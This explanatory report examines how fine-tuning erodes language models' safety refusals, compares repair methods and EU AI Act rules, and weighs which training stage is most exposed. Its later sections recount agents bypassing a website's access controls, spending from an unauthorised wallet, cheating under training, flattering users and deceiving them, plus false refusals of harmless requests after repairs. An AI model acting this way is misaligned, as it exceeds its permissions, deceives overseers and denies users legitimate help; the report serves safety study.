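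SafeMerge recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench and nearly three-quarters on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, without reducing medical accuracy. RESTA gained 2.5 points on HarmBench but lost 5 on AdvBench and about 4 in medical accuracy. All the refusal scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 requests per test. RESTA's gain on HarmBench would then be five requests.

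The full-strength patch ruined the model, which got 20.7 percent of the four-option medical questions right, less than the 25 percent or so expected from guessing. Many of the answers it gave instead of refusing may have been nonsense rather than useful help with poisoning someone. Task arithmetic can help or damage a model depending on α, so a developer cannot safely copy the α value from someone else's repair.

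Even the successful repair did not fix every answer to the 18 prompts the team examined. It did help when the assistant was asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record. Before the repair, the assistant repeated a stock sentence about regulations, and afterwards it refused clearly.

The comparison also leaves out refusals of harmless requests. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied SafeMerge to five public medical, legal and financial models and gave each one 1,000 harmless instructions (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*). False refusals rose by 11 to 19 percentage points, averaging 15. The clinic's patients would notice this even if the medical exam score stayed the same.

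Chhabra and colleagues propose a more selective repair, SPECTRA, which writes the original model's refusal direction r into the tuned weights. It changes a layer's output h to

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r

where Π keeps only the part of h that lies among the directions most active on harmful prompts. A harmful request should therefore produce a strong push towards refusal and a harmless one very little. In a medical version of Llama 2, compliance with harmful medical requests fell from 28.8 to 11.6 percent, medical accuracy did not change and false refusals rose by 0.2 points. In a financial version, compliance with harmful financial requests only fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent. The method also needs separate settings for each model.

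### Reusable safety adapters

A clinic that retrains its model every few months would have to repair the model's safety behaviour each time. SafeGene is designed so that most of this work is done only once for each base model. Wang and colleagues take a safe model, weaken the safety behaviour of a copy and train a LoRA adapter that makes the copy behave like the original. They keep the adapter's changes only in the layers that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. To repair a newly fine-tuned model, they attach this adapter and use a small number of examples to set its strength in each layer.

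Wang and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four tasks, including sorting news articles and judging whether film reviews were positive. The average harmful compliance rate rose from 32.21 percent to 39.91 percent after fine-tuning, but was 28.44 percent with the adapter. Task accuracy was 90.06 percent without the adapter and 90.12 percent with it.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge flagged about 32 percent of answers before fine-tuning, 43 percent after it and 32 percent with the adapter. A second judge, given a sample of the answers, flagged 2.3, 3.3 and 0.5 percent respectively. Both sets of results show that the adapter helped, but they differ on whether it made the model safer than the original. An adapter works only on models with the same architecture, and building one took 3,000 safety examples. The tasks all had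 short, fixed answers, so the clinic cannot assume that the adapter would not harm its written replies.

Han and Takahashi tested their reusable patch, SDA, on eight public versions of Llama-3.2-1B that other people had already fine-tuned. They compared it with RESTA and with SafetyLock, which steers the model's internal state while it runs. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Patch | Safety | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
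|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| SDA | 59.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

Most of SafetyLock's safety gains came with a loss of usefulness. SDA had the best average safety score, but it made three of the eight models worse overall. The knowledge scores are weak evidence about side effects, because even the original chat model scored only 16.9. The makers of some of the eight models had deliberately made them less safe, so the results do not only measure how well the methods repair the damage from benign fine-tuning.

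RESTA did badly on the clinical assistant but reasonably well here. SafeMerge was the best of three methods on the clinical assistant, but it did worse than SafeGene in Wang and colleagues' tests and caused many false refusals in Chhabra and colleagues' tests. Research teams usually find that their own method performs best, perhaps partly because of the settings they choose. Wang and colleagues, for example, adjusted SafeGene's strength for each model but ran the other methods with their default settings. The strength of a repair can matter more than the choice of method, as the ruined clinical model shows.

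### What a careful developer can do now

Researchers have mostly tested these protections one at a time, on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the clinic has to check each step on its own model. If the clinic uses a hosted service, it can take every step below except merging weights, although it may have less control over the training settings.

1. Write the tests before training. They should cover general harmful requests, harmful medical requests, harmless questions that sound alarming and ordinary patient questions with answers the nurses have checked. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals of general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But the share of its answers to fair-lending tests that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 67 to 96 percent.

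2. Keep the original weights, and train a separate adapter if it learns the task well enough. The repairs above all rely on the original model or a close relative of it, and removing an adapter undoes the training completely.

3. Screen the old replies for bad advice, with a strong model to flag them and nurses to decide. Nearly three-quarters of the doctors' replies that Shi and colleagues rated fell outside the two safest marks, so good intentions and real clinicians are not enough.

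4. Start with a low learning rate, warm it up gradually and save several versions of the model. In Qi and colleagues' summarising experiment, a warm-up alone prevented most of the damage to safety.

5. Add about 1 percent of checked refusals, mainly for harmful requests that the model currently answers, and compare the result with a run that leaves them out. The BeaverTails results show why the comparison is necessary.

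6. If the model is still less safe than the original, try merging at low strength and increase it in small steps. Run every test at each step, including the harmless questions, because refusals and medical accuracy alone would not reveal the false refusals that SafeMerge caused.

7. Use more than one judge, and have people read a sample of the answers. Han and Takahashi's three judges agreed unanimously on only 22.4 percent of items, and relying on a single judge could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss.

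8. Compare the finished model with the original model plus a good prompt and the clinic's documents, and use the tuned one only if it does better overall. Repeat the tests after every change to the weights or the prompt. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, one added reminder to act responsibly made a medical model refuse nearly every harmless instruction.

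## Is adaptation the stage where alignment is most exposed?

A clinic that fine-tunes a model on harmless replies may weaken its refusals without knowing it. Cases like this support the claim that alignment is most exposed during adaptation. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers train safety behaviour into a model before anyone adapts it.
2. Adaptation alters the weights that this behaviour depends on.
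3. People who adapt models usually lack the original developer's safety data and tests.
4. Most safety testing covers the original model and not the adapted one.
5. Alignment is less exposed at every other stage.

The first four claims hold up fairly well for fine-tuned models. The fifth does not follow from them, because it also depends on what can go wrong before and after adaptation.

### Safety behaviour before and after fine-tuning

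Safety training usually comes before adaptation, as the argument assumes. Olmo 3's developers trained it to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and most downstream developers start from a chat model that has already been through that stage. But a developer can also make a model safer during pretraining, by leaving out dangerous material so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this approach. Removing text about whole scientific fields seems to give protection that is hard to undo later, although one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss failed. The effects of filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or whether a model refuses, do not last as well.

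If a model never learned how to grow a dangerous virus, weakening its refusals through fine-tuning will not enable it to explain how. A clinic cannot guard against poisoners in the same way, because its medical assistant has to know which doses are lethal. For requests like a poisoner's, safety depends on how the model behaves, which later training can change.

The second premise is true only of fine-tuning, since prompts and retrieval don't change the weights. The damage from fine-tuning can be severe, as it was with UltraMedical. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can also make unsafe answers more specific, more confident and more useful as instructions, because it reinforces the way specialists write.

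However, another medical model trained from the same weights became only slightly less safe. Li and colleagues take this to mean that safety depends on the training objective as well as the data. Nakao and Takemoto likewise conclude that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety, but only if developers design for it. The evidence for the second premise therefore shows that fine-tuning puts safety behaviour at risk, and that the size of the risk depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

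### Who has the safety data and the tests

In 2024, the Stanford HAI brief found that most companies kept their safety mechanisms private even when they released the model, so a customer could not simply repeat the original safety training after fine-tuning. It gave the example of a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that fine-tuning has removed some of the model's protections. The brief called on developers to warn customers about this and give them the tools to restore the protections.

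A clinic with a competent engineer can now manage without the developer's own data. The Allen Institute for AI has published Olmo 3's training data, anyone can download test sets with hundreds of harmful requests, and a small number of well-chosen refusals can sometimes prevent much of the damage from fine-tuning.

The clinic's nurses also know things the original developer does not, such as what patients ask and which mistakes would hurt them. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose dividing the testing accordingly. The original provider would run standard tests on the general model, and the customer would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. If the tuned model gives a harmful answer and the original does not, the customisation is probably at fault.

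This division of labour could leave a gap in testing. Training a model on nurses' replies can weaken its refusals of requests unrelated to nursing, such as how to write malware. The original provider tested those refusals before the clinic's training, and the clinic may not think to test them, so someone has to rerun the general tests on the tuned model.

Some of a tuned model's weakness also comes from how its original developer trained it. Hsiung and colleagues found that the original safety data affects how well refusals survive later training, and they advise companies that sell fine-tuning to favour base models whose refusals hold up well. The clinic can follow that advice only if somebody publishes a comparison of base models, since it would otherwise have to fine-tune and test each candidate itself.

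### Who retests a fine-tuned model

Khan and colleagues write that developers typically assess only the original model and assume that its safety carries over. Their experiments measured how models behave, not what companies do, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Companies may also test their models and keep the results private. Thomson Reuters, however, published its results, including how often its legal model fabricated claims at successive stages of training.

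A company that hosts fine-tuning is well placed to check the result, because it holds both the tuned weights and its own safety tests. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' models. Yet Betley, Dubiński and their colleagues trained broadly misaligned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI does not release. Unless OpenAI made an exception for them, its checks did not prevent this. Automated tests may also miss faults that appear only with a customer's own kind of prompt, like those in some of Dubiński's models.

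With open-weight models, outsiders have to rely on the model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no card, and so disclosed no safety results there. Han and Takahashi collected about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, narrowed them to about 1,300 by keyword, and had a language model check whether each card described the task, the training method, the data and safety. They then picked models for closer study, some with safety notes and some without. A safety note is weaker evidence than a test result, because a card that only repeats the original developer's warnings would count as mentioning safety, but readers would learn nothing from it about the effect of the fine-tuning.

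Fault is harder to trace when one fine-tuned model becomes the starting point for another. If a clinic downloads a medical version of a chat model and trains it further, and the result gives dangerous advice, the fault could lie with the chat model's developer, the developer of the medical version or the clinic itself. Casper and colleagues point out that long supply chains like this make it hard to establish who is accountable.

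*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by the National Research Council Canada for the country's AI safety institute, argues that proper retesting means repeating both the training and the tests across the range of settings a user might choose. It acknowledges that this could take a great deal of computation.

For the clinic, people's time would cost more than the computation. Suppose it tries three learning rates and trains five times at each. At $2.64 per run on Qwen3-8B, the 15 runs would cost about $40. If the clinic then gave each model 400 harmful requests, it would have 6,000 answers to assess, which would take a person 100 hours at one minute each. A judge model could assess most of them, but the clinic would still need to read a sample. Many small organisations will be tempted to skip this testing, and the law seldom requires it of them.

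### The European rule on modified models

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a clinic that fine-tunes such a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the possibility of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

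A typical LoRA run comes nowhere near this. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. LoRA takes about two-thirds of that, or 4ND. Pretraining Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, therefore took roughly

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations

and a third of that is 3.5 × 10²³. The clinic's 4,500 examples come to 5.4 million training tokens. If it trained an adapter for Olmo 3 on them, it would use

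4 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about 1/510,000 of the threshold. The number of weights cancels out, so the ratio would be the same for a model of any size pretrained on the same number of tokens. The clinic would need about 2.3 billion examples to reach the threshold with LoRA.

Much heavier training probably also falls below the threshold of a third of the original computation. Thomson Reuters continued pretraining its legal model on 200 billion tokens, which would exceed the threshold only if the base model had been trained on fewer than 600 billion tokens, about a ninth of the number used for Olmo 3. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning would add to the total, but a company could spend tens of millions of dollars on a specialised model and still not count as its provider under this criterion.

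When a downstream developer can neither find out nor estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model carries systemic risk. Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant from a model with about 3 billion weights. If its 8,000 consultations had 400 tokens each, and they trained every weight for three epochs, the run took about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/190,000 of the lower threshold. Yet the model stopped refusing many requests and began to answer questions about making illegal substances.

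The rule on when modifiers become providers appears to be unchanged. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens "only in exceptional circumstances". A longer set of answers on the Commission's help site for the AI Act repeats the one-third criterion and discusses a package of amendments to the Act that was then still a proposal. Those amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary published three days later, lists no change to the rule. It gives two different dates in 2026 for the guidelines, but the threshold it quotes for general-purpose models matches the 2025 text.

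The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

Even a clinic that crossed the threshold might not have to run safety tests. If it modified an ordinary general-purpose model, its duties would cover only its own changes: documenting them, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the new training data. Only the provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce that risk.

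The Commission set the threshold high so that people can build on existing models without heavy paperwork, and based it on computation because that is simple to check. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and may change its approach as technology develops. But computation is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning alters safety behaviour, since a few hundred training steps can weaken refusals.

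Hacker and Holweg illustrate the gap with an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. The original provider did not do the fine-tuning, and the organisation would not count as a provider if it used little computation, so nobody would have to evaluate the result. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a "consequence scan", a structured check for what could go wrong. If the scan revealed major risks, the organisation would become a provider however little computation it had used.

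Scanning the training data would deal with the hate speech, but it might miss problems with the clinic's model. Many of the models that stopped refusing harmful requests had been trained on data with nothing visibly wrong with it, although Hacker and Holweg assume that well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns. A scan would therefore have to include tests of the finished model, which would make it more expensive. Hacker and Holweg already worry that small organisations lack the capacity for systematic testing.

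The clinic may still be responsible under other laws. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules, and could have to pay for harm caused by a defect. The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, and these depend on what a system is for, not how much computation went into it. According to Mayer Brown, they will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to safety components in products covered by other EU laws, such as medical devices. Whether they would cover an assistant that drafts replies for a nurse depends on how regulators classify it.

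Whoever has access to the tuned model should probably be responsible for retesting it. A hosted service can run its general safety tests on every model it trains, at little cost per customer, and leave the clinic to test the medical advice. When a model is modified through a hosted service, the Commission already treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified it. If the clinic downloads the model instead, the original developer can no longer see what happens to it, so the clinic has to do both kinds of testing or pay someone else to do them.

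### How the other stages compare

Arguing that fine-tuning is the most exposed stage requires comparing it with the other stages. Faults differ between stages in kind and in how far they spread.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Who it affects | Chance of correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns dangerous knowledge | Users of every model built on it | Poor, since knowledge is hard to remove later |
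| Developer's post-training | Training rewards cheating, flattery or other bad behaviour | Users of every product that relies on the model | Good for a hosted model, poor once people have downloaded the weights |
| Downstream fine-tuning | Refusals weaken, or the model gives worse advice | Users of the adapted model and anything built on it | Good if the developer tests and has kept the original |
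| Live use | A prompt misleads the model, or an agent exceeds its instructions | Usually the people involved in one conversation or task | Depends on whether anyone monitors use |

Mistakes in the developer's own training can reach far more people than mistakes made by a clinic. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and, outside testers found, encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version because it ran the model itself. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI has no reliable way to recall.

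Developers' own agents have also misbehaved without any downstream training. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. In one, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether to go ahead.

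These cases suggest that alignment can fail before a customer changes the weights. In the hospital case, the automated grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, which could have reinforced it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, thinks earlier training probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating. If so, the problem began in the developer's post-training.

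Good access to a model does not guarantee good oversight. OpenAI had the weights, the training data, the tests and a safety staff, but took months to discover three of the four incidents it disclosed in October. It has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation. A clinic would be even less likely to notice a problem, though its drafting assistant would also have far fewer ways to cause one. For example, the assistant could not break into a website if the clinic gave it no internet access.

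Other faults appear only when people start to use a model. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026), who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues that even extensive laboratory testing cannot reveal every failure. She proposes having reasoning models search users' reactions for signs that something went wrong. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some deception.

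Incident counts cannot show which stage leaves alignment most exposed. Large developers have many agents, keep detailed logs and face pressure to disclose what they find. A small company with a fine-tuned model may keep no logs or have no reason to publish them, so the lack of reported incidents from such models is weak evidence that they are safe.

Prompts can also lead an unmodified model to give harmful answers, and Casper and colleagues note that both open and closed models are vulnerable to this. But the user normally has to look for a prompt that works, and its effect ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning can make a model comply with undisguised harmful requests, and the change affects everyone who uses the model. The developer also gets no warning when this happens by accident, since the model may do its intended job better than before.

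### Filters outside the model

The harm a model with weakened alignment can do depends partly on the safeguards around it. A hosted service can filter both the messages sent to a customer's fine-tuned model and the model's answers. Suppose a fine-tuned model complies with 60 percent of harmful requests, and a filter blocks 90 percent of the resulting answers. Users would then receive harmful answers to 6 percent of harmful requests, rather than 60 percent.

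The clinic can run a filter around an open-weight model too, and some developers release one with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can switch the filter off. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

A hosted service can also suspend an account or withdraw a model, so accidental damage is easier to contain there if the company monitors what its customers' models do. Filters help less with bad medical advice, because software without the patient's prescription can't easily distinguish a wrong dose from a right one. The clinic depends on the nurse who reads each draft to catch those errors.

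### Risk per model and share of all use

Fine-tuning could be the most dangerous stage for each model that goes through it and still account for little of the harm from AI overall, because many products rely on models that no customer has fine-tuned. If a is the share of harmful requests that go to fine-tuned models, and d is the average rise in the harmful compliance rate that fine-tuning causes, then fine-tuning raises the rate across all harmful requests by a × d. A mistake by the original developers that raises the rate of the unmodified models by e would add (1 − a) × e.

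Suppose tuned models receive 5 percent of harmful requests and become 30 percentage points more compliant. The overall rise is 1.5 points. A developer's mistake that made the unmodified models only 2 points more compliant would add 1.9 points, which is more. The two effects are equal when

a = e / (d + e)

or 6.25 percent in this example. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for a. They show why a large drop in safety in individual tuned models does not establish that fine-tuning is the main source of risk across all use.

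The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the fifth premise. If a downstream developer fine-tunes a model, that is probably when its refusals are most likely to weaken by accident, and it is often the stage with the least testing afterwards. But nobody has shown that downstream fine-tuning is the most exposed stage for deployed models as a whole, and the original developer's post-training is at least as strong a candidate.

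The calculation could understate the importance of fine-tuning because people with harmful aims do not choose models at random. If a clinic publishes a tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests, a person who wants help poisoning someone can download it, even if hardly anyone else does.
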